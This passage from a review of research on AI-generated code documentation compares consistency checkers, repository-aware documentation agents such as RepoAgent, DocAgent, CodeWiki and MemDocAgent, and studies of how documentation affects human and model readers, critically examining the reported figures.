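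The share of false alarms would be much higher in real projects, because most of their documentation is consistent. Suppose that 11% of 1,000 pairs are inconsistent, the share that Xu and colleagues found in the functions they checked. At the same rates, METAMON would find 53 of the 110 inconsistencies but raise about 165 false alarms among the other 890 pairs, so about three quarters of its alarms would be false.

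Most scores were exactly 0, often because the documentation was too vague for the model to decide. This is a problem in a checker for generated text, since vague documentation can avoid being flagged. Lee and colleagues examined 21 inconsistent pairs that METAMON had confidently passed, and attributed 16 of these errors to poor reasoning, such as treating one half as less than one third. GPT-4 did better on these, so newer models would probably make fewer such errors.

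### Looking for conflicting fragments

Xu and colleagues' checker, DocPrism, doesn't run any code, which makes it easier to use across languages. It gives a model one function, its documentation, and a form to fill in. The model summarizes both texts, then records whether the documentation describes something the code does not do, whether the two conflict, and whether the code does something the documentation leaves out. For each problem, it quotes the relevant fragments and explains the conflict.

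A separate program then discards everything in the last category. This step matters because documentation is supposed to leave out most details of the code. With ordinary prompts, Llama 3.1 70B flagged more than 90% of functions, mostly in projects that people use without much trouble. DocPrism flagged 17% with the same model.

One mismatch it found was in a TypeScript function in the Hoppscotch project. According to the documentation, the function returns the highest index plus 1, but the code returns the highest index itself. A checker can't determine which is wrong, so automatically correcting the documentation might document a bug.

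Of the 337 functions that DocPrism flagged, 211 had a real inconsistency, a precision of 0.63. Precision ranged from 0.56 in C++ to 0.70 in TypeScript. Almost half of the false alarms came from faulty reasoning and 35% from missing information about what a called function does. For example, the model wrongly flagged a statement that a function printed bug information because it lacked the code for the `info()` call that supplied the information. ReFEree's retrieval step might have prevented this error.

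The large test can't show how many errors DocPrism missed. To measure this, Xu and colleagues fully labeled 52 Python functions, and they report a recall of 0.71. This appears to be a misprint, because the table's other figures imply that DocPrism found five of six inconsistent functions, a recall of 0.83. With only six cases, neither number is a very reliable estimate of recall.

DocPrism deserves to be taken seriously mainly because it was tested on documentation as it stands in real projects. Xu and colleagues compared it with C4RLLaMA, a specialized model whose training and test data pair code with comments from different versions. C4RLLaMA had a precision of 0.83 on a sample of those artificial pairs, but when given 500 real Java functions it flagged all of them, with a precision of 0.08. The results for METAMON and ReFEree come only from planted errors, so a project should try them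 on its own documentation before relying on them.

Xu and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to check each flagged function, which comes to 28 to 84 hours for all 337. That is a lot of time for a volunteer project, but far less than reading all 1,991 functions with the same care would take.

### Claims that the code cannot confirm

Some false statements don't conflict with any visible code. Kang and colleagues describe a method that sets how a program compresses files. According to the generated comment, the method accepted any option from a list, but according to the human-written comment, the software currently supported only four. This limit did not appear in the method or its class. Statements about the reasons for a design, plans for later versions and when to use a function raise the same problem. A checker that uses only the code as evidence will either miss false claims of this kind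 or reject true ones.

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Issue Retrieval and Verification Enhanced Supplementary Code Comment Generation*, looked for the missing evidence in issue reports. Their method, IsComment, gives a model the code and the issue linked to it. The model picks out sentences about functionality, reasons, performance, concepts or rules for use, and writes comments from them. For a method named `pauseConsumers`, a comment generated from the code alone mostly restated the name. The issue contained the useful fact that a paused consumer requests no more messages from the server.

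Two filters then remove unsupported sentences. A sentence must mention a name from the code or score above zero on SIDE, the metric that compares comments directly with code. It must also resemble at least one sentence in the issue, with an embedding similarity above 0.6. About 30% of the sentences generated with GPT-4o failed at least one filter.

The test used 443 methods from ten Apache projects. When GPT-4o was given only the code, its comments covered at least one sentence of the human comment for 35.8% of the methods. IsComment raised this to 88.4%, or 83.9% after filtering. However, the dataset made the task easier, because Zou and colleagues kept only human comments that shared more than 70% of their words with a sentence in the issue. The result shows that a model can find a reason that is present in the issue, but the test did not measure how often issues include one.

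The second filter also checks only whether sentences are similar, and similar sentences can have opposite meanings, such as "requests more messages" and "requests no more messages". In a check of 100 sentence pairs, the similarity threshold classified 86 correctly. A generated reason that matches the discussion can still be wrong if the developers later changed their minds. A project that uses this method should keep a link to the issue beside each generated reason until someone who knows the code has read both.

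## Giving the model the context of a whole repository

Issues can supply reasons that the code lacks. Many other facts missing from generated documentation are in the code, just not in the function that the model sees. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not have reported the two-second default of Spring's shutdown method, because the prompt contained only the method. A larger prompt could have helped in several ways:

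| What the model sees | What it could add to that Javadoc |
|---|---|
| The method alone | What the method sets, going by its name |
| Other documented methods from Spring | The project's usual phrasing and layout |
| Code that calls the method or uses its value | The default, and what happens to tasks that arrive during the quiet period |
| The whole repository | The related timeout setting, and how both fit into shutting down an application |

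More context isn't automatically better. A long prompt costs more, and the model may overlook the one line that matters.

### Examples from the same project

Projects have their own vocabulary and commenting habits. Ahmed and Devanbu (2022), in *Few-shot training LLMs for project-specific code-summarization*, tested whether Codex could pick these up from ten examples, using four Java and four Python projects from CodeXGLUE. Each prompt contained ten documented functions, followed by the one to document. The examples came either from other projects or from earlier code in the same project.

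Same-project examples raised the average BLEU score from 21.74 to 24.37, and all eight projects improved. Much of the gain came from one project, geopackage-android, which went from 26.97 to 39.46. Without it, the average gain falls from 2.63 points to 1.22, which is below the 2 points that Roy and colleagues considered the minimum for a reliable difference. In four projects, the gain was not statistically significant. The jump in geopackage-android suggests that many of its comments follow nearly the same pattern, which Codex could copy. Copying the pattern helps a project that wants uniform comments, but an example about another method rarely supplies a default value missing from the documentation.

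The benefit of adding examples leveled off quickly. On 1,000 Java functions from various projects, the score was 19.76 with five examples, 21.88 with ten and 21.46 with fifteen. With a single example, Ahmed and Devanbu averaged only 6.22 across languages, whereas Khan and Uddin got 20.63 from Codex on the same benchmark. The difference probably comes from how the two teams laid out the prompt and trimmed the output. A reported gain from extra context therefore depends partly on how good the simpler prompt was.

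Sarker and Ifty's Javadoc dataset, which they describe as context-aware, provides only the names of the package and the enclosing class as context. For the method that gets a bot's ID, the package is `discord4j.core.object`, which indicates that the code deals with Discord, a chat service. They did not test the models without these names, so we can't tell from their scores whether the names help. With three examples instead of one, Llama 3.1's score rose from 42 to 45, and the score of a smaller coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder, rose from 41 to 47.

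Llama's score of 66 after fine-tuning is a poor guide to how it would do on a project it had never seen. Sarker and Ifty don't report keeping the ten repositories separate when they split the data for training and testing, so the model may have been tested on projects it had seen in training. A model that a maintainer fine-tunes on their own project would have the same advantage.

### Callers, callees and the order of writing

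A function's callers (the code that uses it) show what it is for, and its callees (the code that it uses) show much of what it does. Luo, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *RepoAgent*, built a system that adds both to the prompt. It works only on Python projects, in five steps:

1. Parse every Python file and arrange the classes and functions in a tree that follows the project's folders.
2. Use Jedi, a code analysis tool, to link each function or class to its callers and callees. Ignore circular links.
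3. Start with code that depends on nothing else in the project and work upward, so that the documentation of a function's callees exists before the model reaches the function itself.
4. Give the model the tree, the code, the callers and callees and, optionally, documentation it has already written for lower-level code.
5. When a developer commits a change, rewrite the entry for any function whose own code or set of callers has changed.

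RepoAgent does not rewrite a function's documentation when the only change is to another function it calls. Luo and colleagues justify this by the principle that high-level code should not depend on low-level details, but real code often does. If a helper's default changes from two seconds to five, the documentation of a function that relies on it can become false, and RepoAgent will not correct it.

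The entries include a sample of the function's output. The prompt instructs the model to make up this sample, so a maintainer should replace it with output from a real run.

Raters preferred RepoAgent's documentation to the human-written version for 105 of 150 classes and functions from the Transformers library (70%) and 137 of 150 from LlamaIndex (91%). Only one person judged each pair. The test was blind, but RepoAgent's fixed layout probably made its entries easy to recognize. The raters chose the better text overall and did not count errors.

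Luo and colleagues also tested the alternative of putting as much code as possible into the prompt. They asked the model to name the callers and callees of 180 functions and classes, with up to 128,000 tokens of context. It found only some of them, and fewer as the context grew. RepoAgent avoids this problem because it gets the links from Jedi. However, the model's answers were also checked against Jedi's output, so the test could not reveal any links that Jedi misses. The models date from early 2024, and newer ones probably handle long prompts better. Even so, using a model to guess these links makes little sense when an ordinary program can list them.

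### Separate agents for reading, searching, writing and checking

RepoAgent gives the model the same kinds of context for every function. Yang, Simoulin and colleagues (2025), in *DocAgent*, kept the dependencies-first order but let the model request what it needs. DocAgent splits the work into roles, each with its own instructions for the same language model:

- The reader examines a function and lists what is missing, such as a callee's code, an example of a call or an explanation of an algorithm.
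- The searcher fetches this from the repository or the web. The reader can then ask for more.
- The writer drafts the docstring.
- The verifier approves the draft or returns it, to the writer for a problem with format and to the reader for missing information.

An orchestrator manages the cycle and ends it after a set number of rounds. If the collected material is too long, the orchestrator trims the ends of the longest pieces. This keeps the prompt within its limit but could remove a line needed to write the docstring.

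With GPT-4o mini, 95.74% of the project-specific names in DocAgent's docstrings existed in the repository, compared with 61.10% when a plain prompt gave the model only the function. This is a reasonable check for fabricated content, but not for technical inaccuracies. For example, a false claim that a method throws a `MathException` would pass in any project with a class of that name. The published counts also don't match the percentages. For DocAgent, 265 confirmed names out of 305 would be 86.9%, and for the plain prompt the table lists more confirmed names (366) than names (347). Because the plain prompt included no context, the comparison can't show whether DocAgent's separate roles contributed anything beyond the extra information.

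The evidence that the order of writing matters is stronger. When DocAgent processed code in random order, the share of names in its documentation that existed in the code fell from 94.64% to 86.75% in a sample of 50 functions and classes, and a model judge's average helpfulness rating fell from 3.88 to 3.44 out of 5. The searcher could still fetch the same code but was less likely to find documentation for it. Having that documentation apparently helps a model more than having the code alone.

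### Building an overview from its parts

A complete set of docstrings still doesn't tell a newcomer how a program fits together. Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues (2025), in *CodeWiki*, designed a system that writes pages about modules (groups of related code) and combines them into an overview:

1. Map the dependencies between functions, classes and other components in any of seven programming languages.
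2. Find the entry points, which are components that nothing else in the repository depends on, such as a command that users run. Starting from these, divide the code by feature into a tree of modules, using only the components' names.
3. Assign an agent to each module at the bottom of the tree. The agent reads the module's source code and can follow dependencies into other modules.
4. If a module is too large or too varied, let its agent split it and pass the parts to new agents, up to three levels deep.
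5. Write the page for each larger module from the pages beneath it, and finish with an overview of the repository, including diagrams.

This method works on a repository of almost any size because no single step has to process all the code. But the higher-level pages summarize other summaries, so an error in a module's page can spread to the overview, and a detail that the lower-level pages omit is unlikely to reappear.

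Cognition AI, the company behind DeepWiki, has not made that system's method public, so researchers can evaluate only the finished pages.

### Carrying memory from one page to the next

When different agents write different pages, the pages can contradict each other. *Remember Your Trace* reports that, across existing systems, a model judge found contradictions in an average of 13% of page pairs linked by a dependency. The paper's system, MemDocAgent, uses a single agent that documents functions and classes first, then modules, then the repository.

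The agent stores every finished page in a shared memory, along with a list of the page's claims and a quality score. For each new page, it reads the relevant code and earlier pages, then writes a draft. To verify the draft, the agent grades it, and a separate model compares its claims with those on related pages that scored well. If the two scores average below 0.9, the agent revises the draft, normally no more than twice, and keeps the best version. It clears its working context before starting the next page but keeps the shared memory.

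This check can raise false alarms. In a printed example, the draft described PySnooper, a debugging tool, as a library with no commands of its own. The checker flagged this as conflicting with an earlier statement that PySnooper traces code and inspects variables, and the system prompted the agent to fix it. Both statements can be true, so the fix could remove a correct fact. The check can also miss an error that two pages share.

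### CodeWiki's test on seven projects

Hoang and colleagues compared CodeWiki with DeepWiki on seven actively maintained projects. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 each turned a project's official documentation into a rubric, and the three versions were then combined. The final rubric is a tree of topics with specific requirements at the bottom, such as "DeepDoc Visual Parser for complex layouts". Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT OSS 120B and Kimi K2) searched the generated pages and scored each requirement 1 if the pages covered it adequately or 0 if they did not.

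A requirement's score is the average of its three marks. The score for a topic is the weighted average of the items beneath it:

*S* = (*w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*S*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

Here each *S*ᵢ is an item's score and each *w*ᵢ is its weight, which reflects its importance. The same formula then combines topics into larger topics until one score remains. A small invented rubric for Python's *math* module could look like this:

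| Topic | Requirement | Weight of requirement | Marks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing numbers (weight 3) | Relative tolerance | 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| Comparing numbers (weight 3) | Absolute tolerance | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 |
| Rounding (weight 1) | Rounding up and down | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 |

Comparing numbers gets (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.33) / 3 = 0.78, and the module gets (3 × 0.78 + 1 × 0.67) / 4 = 0.75, or 75%.

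Each published score also has a ± value, which measures how much the judges disagreed. It starts with the standard deviation σ of the marks for each requirement and combines these up the tree:

σ = √(*w*₁²σ₁² + … + *w*ₖ²σₖ²) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ)

This comes to 20 points in the small example, but it averaged 3.84 points for CodeWiki and 3.60 for DeepWiki in the real test, partly because the rubrics there had 46 to 96 requirements each. These values don't measure how much a score would change if the system wrote the pages again.

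The results were:

| Project | Language | Lines of code | CodeWiki | DeepWiki | Requirements met (CodeWiki, DeepWiki, total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Python | 229,909 | 82.45 | 73.04 | 59, 54, 67 |
| Svelte | JavaScript | 124,576 | 71.96 | 68.51 | 80, 76, 96 |
| Puppeteer | TypeScript | 136,302 | 83.00 | 64.46 | 74, 60, 82 |
| ML-Agents | C# | 86,106 | 79.78 | 74.80 | 42, 39, 46 |
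| Logstash | Java | 117,485 | 57.90 | 54.80 | 38, 38, 57 |
| Wazuh | C | 1,446,730 | 64.17 | 68.68 | 34, 39, 46 |
| Electron | C++ | 184,234 | 42.30 | 44.10 | 48, 54, 92 |
| Average | | | 68.79 | 64.06 | |

Two open-source alternatives, OpenDeepWiki and deepwiki-open, averaged 47.13 and 50.05.

CodeWiki's average lead of 4.73 points depends heavily on Puppeteer, a library for controlling web browsers, and falls to 2.4 points without it. If the seven projects were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the lead would run from about −2 to 12 points, so the test doesn't establish which system is better overall. The differences between projects are much larger than the average difference between the systems, so a maintainer learns little from the averages about how either system would do on their own code.

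CodeWiki scored lower than DeepWiki on both the C project, Wazuh, and the C++ project, Electron. Hoang and colleagues attribute the low scores to features of these languages, such as pointers and manual memory management. That is plausible, but the test included only one project per language, so it can't separate the effect of the language from that of the project. CodeWiki also scored lower on Logstash, a Java project, than on Wazuh. Electron is a framework for building desktop applications, and much of its official documentation is for people who build with it, so an accurate overview of its internal structure could still omit many of the topics they need.

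### What the rubric scores leave out

The judges received the generated pages and the rubric, but not the code. In the invented example, a page that gave the default relative tolerance as 1e-5 would probably still get full marks for covering relative tolerance. False statements about anything outside the rubric did not lower the score. CodeWiki's 83.00 on Puppeteer therefore means that its pages covered most of the official topics, weighted by importance, not that 83% of their statements were true.

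People did not fully verify the rubrics. Hoang and colleagues report a "semantic reliability" of 73.65% and a "structural reliability" of 70.84%, but these figures only compare the models' rubrics with one another. The first measures how similar the requirements are in meaning, and the second compares tree depth, number of items and mix of weights. All three models could make the same mistakes about what matters to users. Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote CodeWiki's pages, which could give CodeWiki an advantage if the model favors the same topics in both tasks.

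In a very small human check, a business analyst, an AI researcher and a software engineer compared the two systems' pages for OpenHands, Svelte and Puppeteer without knowing which system had written them. They preferred CodeWiki in seven of nine comparisons. If each choice were a coin flip, CodeWiki would win at least seven about one time in 11. More importantly, CodeWiki already had the higher rubric scores on all three projects. The participants did not compare pages for Wazuh or Electron, where a preference for DeepWiki would have been better evidence that the rubric scores match human judgment.

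Contamination is also possible, because the project snapshots contain code and documentation written before Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended in March 2025. The model could have learned about Electron or Svelte from any of that older material. The snapshots date from August and September 2025, and Hoang and colleagues nevertheless call this gap strong evidence against leakage.

### Checking the same kinds of system for truth

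*Remember Your Trace* tested claims against the code, which CodeWiki's benchmark did not do. All the open-source systems documented the same 20 Python projects with the same model. A model split the pages into claims, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the code supported each one. The truthfulness score multiplies the share of checkable claims that the code supports by the share of all claims that are relevant to the code. These are the scores with GPT-5 mini:

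| System | Functions and classes | Modules | Whole repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt with direct dependencies | 0.761 | 0.766 | 0.696 |
| RepoAgent | 0.850 | – | – |
| DocAgent | 0.831 | – | – |
| CodeWiki | – | 0.597 | 0.708 |
| MemDocAgent | 0.974 | 0.924 | 0.959 |

RepoAgent and DocAgent did better than the single prompt, but DocAgent's more elaborate process did not outperform RepoAgent's fixed procedure. With GPT-5 mini, CodeWiki's module pages scored well below the single prompt's, but with Qwen3-Coder, the other model in the study, they scored higher (0.769 against 0.666). The benefit of splitting and reassembling a repository therefore seems to depend on the model. DeepWiki scored 0.762 overall, compared with CodeWiki's 0.653 with GPT-5 mini and 0.772 with Qwen3-Coder. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier test, in which CodeWiki used a larger model.

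MemDocAgent's lead needs confirmation because its published scores conflict. In the main results, its overall truthfulness is 0.916 with Qwen3-Coder and 0.952 with GPT-5 mini. In a later table that divides the same 20 projects by size, it scores only 0.741 on the smaller half and 0.750 on the larger, behind both RepoAgent and DocAgent. Those two scores are too low to average to either overall figure. The system also revises its drafts until they score well on criteria similar to the test's, which would raise its score even if readers noticed no difference.

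The study also tested MemDocAgent and DocAgent on Electron, where MemDocAgent scored 0.930 for truthfulness and DocAgent 0.810. If these figures are right, a model can write mostly true statements about a large C++ project. CodeWiki's low score on Electron would then come more from missing topics than from false claims, though the systems differ too much to be sure. The truthfulness and coverage scores in these studies don't measure whether the pages help someone answer a question or fix a bug.

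### The cost of more context

With GPT-5 mini, RepoAgent needed about 6 hours to document the 20 Python projects, MemDocAgent 55 and DocAgent 62. CodeWiki took just over an hour, but it wrote only 80 pages, while each of the others wrote more than 3,000. MemDocAgent takes a reported 58 seconds per page with Qwen3-Coder, so it would need about six days to document a large project such as Electron, which has 9,190 functions and classes.

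MemDocAgent's model fees for the 20 projects were $75, or about two cents per page. *Remember Your Trace* describes this as slightly cheaper than DocAgent, but the comparison looks like a mistake. The dollar totals for all the other systems are identical to their seconds per page, so they may have been copied from the wrong column.

Review costs far more than generation, whatever the exact fees. At five minutes each, reading MemDocAgent's 3,497 pages would take about 290 hours. A mature project can avoid most of that work by generating only the documentation it lacks. For a missing docstring, the evidence favors a fairly simple prompt containing the function, its callers and callees, their existing documentation and a few recent examples from the project. Writing a missing overview requires a system that can read the whole repository. The project's maintainers can then list the topics they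 expect the overview to cover, as in a rubric, and check the claims under each topic against the code.

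## Testing whether the documentation helps its readers

Documentation can cover every topic in a rubric and contain only true statements, yet still not help its reader complete a task. A more direct test is to give a reader the documentation and a task, then measure whether they complete it. The reader can be a person or a language model. Testing models is much cheaper, and the results are also useful because coding agents now read documentation too. However, these results are less certain evidence of what people need.

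### Three tasks on 12 Python projects

Wang and colleagues built SWD-Bench, which uses language models to test documentation for 12 established Python projects, including Django and pylint. From about 177,400 proposed changes on GitHub, they kept 4,170 that added functionality and that maintainers had reviewed and merged. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a description of each new feature. The reader then has three tasks:

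- Decide whether the feature exists in a particular version of the project.
- Name the files that implement it (two on average).
- Fill in details that have been blanked out of the description, such as the name of a parameter (seven or eight on average).

To limit costs, Wang and colleagues used a random sample of 480 features. The readers were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not browse the documentation, so a search program gave them the passages most similar to each question, up to 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens.

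The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores out of 100 with the highest limit. In the first task, guessing would earn 50. The second task uses F1 scores. If a feature is in two files and the reader names one of them and one wrong file, the score is 50. The third column shows the share of blanks filled in exactly. The human-written documentation consists of the project's own docstrings, comments, READMEs and documentation pages.

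| Documentation | Feature exists? | Files (F1) | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.63 | 31.55 | 19.66 |
| Human-written | 62.97 | 68.17 | 28.09 |
| Generated from each function or class alone | 60.94 | 63.21 | 27.85 |
| DeepWiki | 56.09 | 57.25 | 26.37 |
| AutoDoc | 60.78 | 64.72 | 27.09 |
| DocAgent | 63.13 | 65.96 | 28.26 |
| RepoAgent | 69.53 | 71.11 | 30.05 |
| RepoAgent and source code, half each | 76.25 | 80.39 | 31.31 |

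For finding files, having any documentation mattered far more than who or what wrote it. RepoAgent's documentation scored 2.94 points higher than the human text, but with 480 features that difference could be chance. RepoAgent also scored higher in the other two tasks, with both readers and at all three limits, but all of these comparisons used the same 480 features.

The file task partly measures how the documentation is organized, because each passage came with the path of its documentation file. A docstring is in the source file, so its path is the answer. RepoAgent's documentation follows the project's folders, while DeepWiki's pages cover whole modules. Wang and colleagues also replaced DeepWiki's references to code, such as "main.py 1-100", with the code itself, which may have removed some of the file names that the reader needed.

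Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the questions and all the generated documentation except DeepWiki's. Because the search program chose passages by their similarity to the question, shared phrasing could have given the Claude-written documentation an advantage over DeepWiki's and the human-written text. Shared phrasing can't explain why RepoAgent did better than DocAgent, since both used the same model.

The low scores for details have several possible causes. Some blanks asked for the reasons behind a feature, which were taken from issues and commit messages, so a tool that reads only code could not have supplied them. It is also unclear which features the paper includes. Wang and colleagues write that they focused on changes merged before the documented version, but in 49% of the entries the feature did not exist yet. If the other two tasks include those entries, readers had to find details that no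 documentation of that version could contain.

Replacing half of RepoAgent's text with source code improved all three scores, and the file score rose by more than nine points. The benchmark shows that documentation helps readers who can't see the code. Wang and colleagues did not test source code alone, so their results don't show how much documentation adds for contributors who can see the code.

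### Full marks for a document without the answers

One question in SWD-Bench shows how a model judge can miss a difference that matters to readers. The question is about Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of how a project's modules depend on each other. It has four blanks and covers how these diagrams treat imports needed only for type checking. The relevant code is spread over three files.

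RepoAgent's documentation named the special type of link that the diagrams use for such imports, and the reader filled in all four blanks correctly. The documentation generated from each function or class alone described the same code only in general terms, and the reader got all four wrong. Yet a model judge rating qualities such as completeness and usefulness gave both documents 5 out of 5.

Wang and colleagues chose this example to support their argument, so it doesn't show how often judges fail in this way. The failure is understandable, because the judge lacked knowledge of the repository and nothing in a fluent, general description shows what is missing.

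### A gain of five issues

Wang and colleagues also tested whether documentation helps an agent fix bugs. They gave SWE-Agent, an open-source coding agent, 57 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real reports with tests that check each fix. Without extra documentation, the agent solved 25 (43.86%). With up to 4,096 tokens of relevant documentation, it solved 27 using DeepWiki's, 28 using each of AutoDoc's and DocAgent's, and 30 (52.63%) using RepoAgent's.

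The paper describes the best result as a 20% improvement, which is a gain of only five issues, from 25 to 30. Even if RepoAgent's documentation led to five new fixes and spoiled none, chance would produce a split that one-sided about one time in 16. The four systems rank in the same order as they do in the three tasks, which Wang and colleagues take as support for their benchmark, but the order here depends on differences of one to three issues.

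The discussion of these results covers only the generated documentation. For a mature project, a comparison with its existing documentation would be more useful. SWE-Agent could also search the repository in every run, and the code presumably still had its docstrings, so the agent had access to some documentation when it made the 25 fixes.

### Rewriting a function from its docstring

Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026), in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, propose a strict standard for docstrings: a docstring is complete if a model can use it to rewrite the function. Their tool, Documentary, works toward this in a loop:

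1. A model writes the function's code from the docstring and the rest of the file.
2. The same model compares this code with the original and lists the differences.
3. If the two versions behave differently, the model revises the docstring to cover the differences and tries again, normally up to five times.

With GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, 127 of 238 functions (53.4%) could be rewritten to give the same test results as the originals, compared with 81 (34.0%) when the docstrings came from a single prompt. The model's own assessments were less reliable than the tests, and only 66.4% of the docstrings it labelled complete were complete.

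In another experiment, the model saw a function's docstring but not its code, and had to predict the values that the project's tests expected. It got 280 of 480 right with the original docstrings, 337 with docstrings from a single prompt and 356 with Documentary's. A single prompt, without the loop, produced three quarters of the improvement. The score with the original docstrings may have been low partly because many functions had none. In the sample of 238 functions from the same pool of projects, only 47% had a docstring.

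The model would have answered more tests correctly from the code than from any of the docstrings. Eghbali and colleagues kept only tests that it could answer correctly from the code, so it would have got all 480 right.

A correct prediction doesn't show that the whole docstring is true, because a test based on use finds only the errors that affect the chosen task. One of the printed examples is a function from the OpenHands project that reads a list of websites (origins) allowed to contact a server. According to Documentary's docstring, if nobody has set the list, "it defaults to an empty tuple, allowing all origins". The model used this to predict the empty tuple correctly, while the other docstrings led it to predict an empty list. But nothing in the function supports the claim about allowing all origins, and an empty list of permitted sites would normally allow none. Someone who relied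 on that claim could badly misjudge the server's security.

### What people gain

Kruse, Puhlfürß and Maalej (2024), in *Can Developers Prompt?*, tested how well people understood code before and after reading generated documentation. Thirty students and twenty professionals studied two short Python functions from Karabo, the control system of a research facility, and answered true-or-false questions. Then they generated documentation with GPT-4, read it and answered again. The table shows how many people answered correctly, combining two groups that used different prompts.

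| Question | Students (of 30) | Professionals (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the easier function return a list of Boolean values? | 24 → 29 | 18 → 17 |
| Does the easier function take an iterable as input? | 28 → 25 | 19 → 16 |
| Does the harder function change the date's time zone to UTC? | 13 → 24 | 11 → 16 |
| Does the harder function parse JSON data into a dictionary? | 12 → 26 | 16 → 16 |

The students improved most, mainly on the harder function. On the second question, both groups did worse after reading the documentation. The generated text described the input in less technical language instead of calling it an "iterable" (anything a program can loop over), and many participants found this confusing. Plain wording can therefore make documentation harder to use for readers who already know the technical term.

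These gains probably overstate the benefit of the documentation, because everyone answered the same questions a second time after spending more time with the code and writing their own comment. No comparison group took the second test without documentation or with human-written documentation.

Eghbali and colleagues compared Documentary's docstrings with the human-written originals, but with only 11 participants. Each person made six small changes to code from projects such as Keras and requests, half with the original docstring and half with one from Documentary. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the originals 2.58 on average for helping them understand the code, and Documentary's docstrings 3.76. For help in changing the code, the average ratings were 2.15 and 2.85.

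The average total time was 6.48 minutes in both cases. Eghbali and colleagues chose changes that tests could check, but they don't report how many of the participants' changes passed. Participants preferred the longer docstrings, but the study doesn't show that they worked better with them.

Comments also had no significant effect on how well beginners understood model-written code in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025). The beginners correctly worked out what the code did in only 52 of 160 tasks. The study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit from comments.

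Inaccurate comments can do harm. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether generated assertions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that specifies what must be true of a function's result. The programmers saw each assertion with its function, which already had a docstring. Most assertions also came with a comment explaining them, which could be accurate, too strict, too loose or wrong.

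In one example, the assertion checks that a function returns the sorted elements that two lists share, without repeats. The too-strict comment adds that each element must appear exactly once in each list. The assertion does not require this, but a reader would easily accept the error.

Overall, the comments did not help the programmers. They judged 74% of the correct assertions correctly but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than guessing, and they were about equally confident in both cases. The odds of a correct judgment were 42% lower with low-quality comments than with accurate ones. Yet programmers who saw low-quality comments were more confident than those who saw none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). A maintainer's confidence after reviewing generated text is therefore not reliable evidence that the text is correct.

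### Incorrect documentation and missing documentation

Language models are affected in a similar way. Macke and Doyle (2024), in *Testing the Effect of Code Documentation on Large Language Model Code Understanding*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write tests for 164 short Python functions. To write a test that passes, a model has to predict correctly what the function does with a given input. Macke and Doyle varied the documentation that came with the code:

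| Documentation | GPT-3.5: tests passed | GPT-4: tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 78.5% |
| Correct docstring | No significant difference from none | No significant difference from none |
| Docstring or comment from a different function | 22.1% | 68.1% |

Incorrect documentation was clearly worse than none. The one benefit of correct documentation was that the tests covered more of each function's code. When Macke and Doyle deleted random lines from the docstrings, the effects were small.

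The incorrect documentation in this experiment was extreme, because it described an entirely different function. An outdated docstring in a real project is usually wrong about one detail, which might do less damage but is harder to notice. The correct docstrings could add little, because the functions were short and the models could see all the code.

*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) supports the finding on missing documentation. It tested seven models on writing whole classes when given all, some or none of the docstrings. The docstrings had no significant effect on how often the code passed its tests or on the kinds of error it contained.

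These results seem to conflict with SWD-Bench, where documentation more than doubled the score for finding files. The most likely explanation is that the readers in SWD-Bench could not see the code. A project's users are often in that position because they read a reference page and never open the source, so a missing page is a real loss to them. Contributors and agents working in the code probably lose little when a docstring is missing, and a false one can hurt them more than an accurate one would help.

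### Context files in projects that already have documentation

Coding agents can open any file in a repository, including its existing documentation. Many projects still add a context file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent receives at the start of every session. It typically describes the code's layout, the commands for running tests and the project's conventions. Several agents can generate this file on request, which makes it a good way to test whether generated text adds anything to a project that people have already documented.

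*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written a context file. The agents worked with no context file, a model-generated one, or the developers' own. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model used by the agent | No context file | Model-written | Developer-written |
|---|---|---|---|
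| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3 30B Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

Neither the developers' files nor the generated ones made a statistically significant difference compared with having no file, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. On 300 tasks from more popular projects, generated files lowered the average success rate by half a percentage point. They also raised the cost per task by 20% in the popular projects and 23% in the others.

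The agents followed the files. For example, they used the tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the higher cost. But the overviews in the files did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps before an agent first opened a file that needed changing.

Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the generated files mostly repeated existing documentation. To check, they deleted the README and other text files, the documentation folder and the example code, then repeated the test with three of the agents. Generated context files now improved the success rate by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. But the models had written these files before the deletion, so they could have copied facts from the human documentation. The result supports their suspicion, but it doesn't show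 that a model could have replaced the deleted documentation by reading the code.

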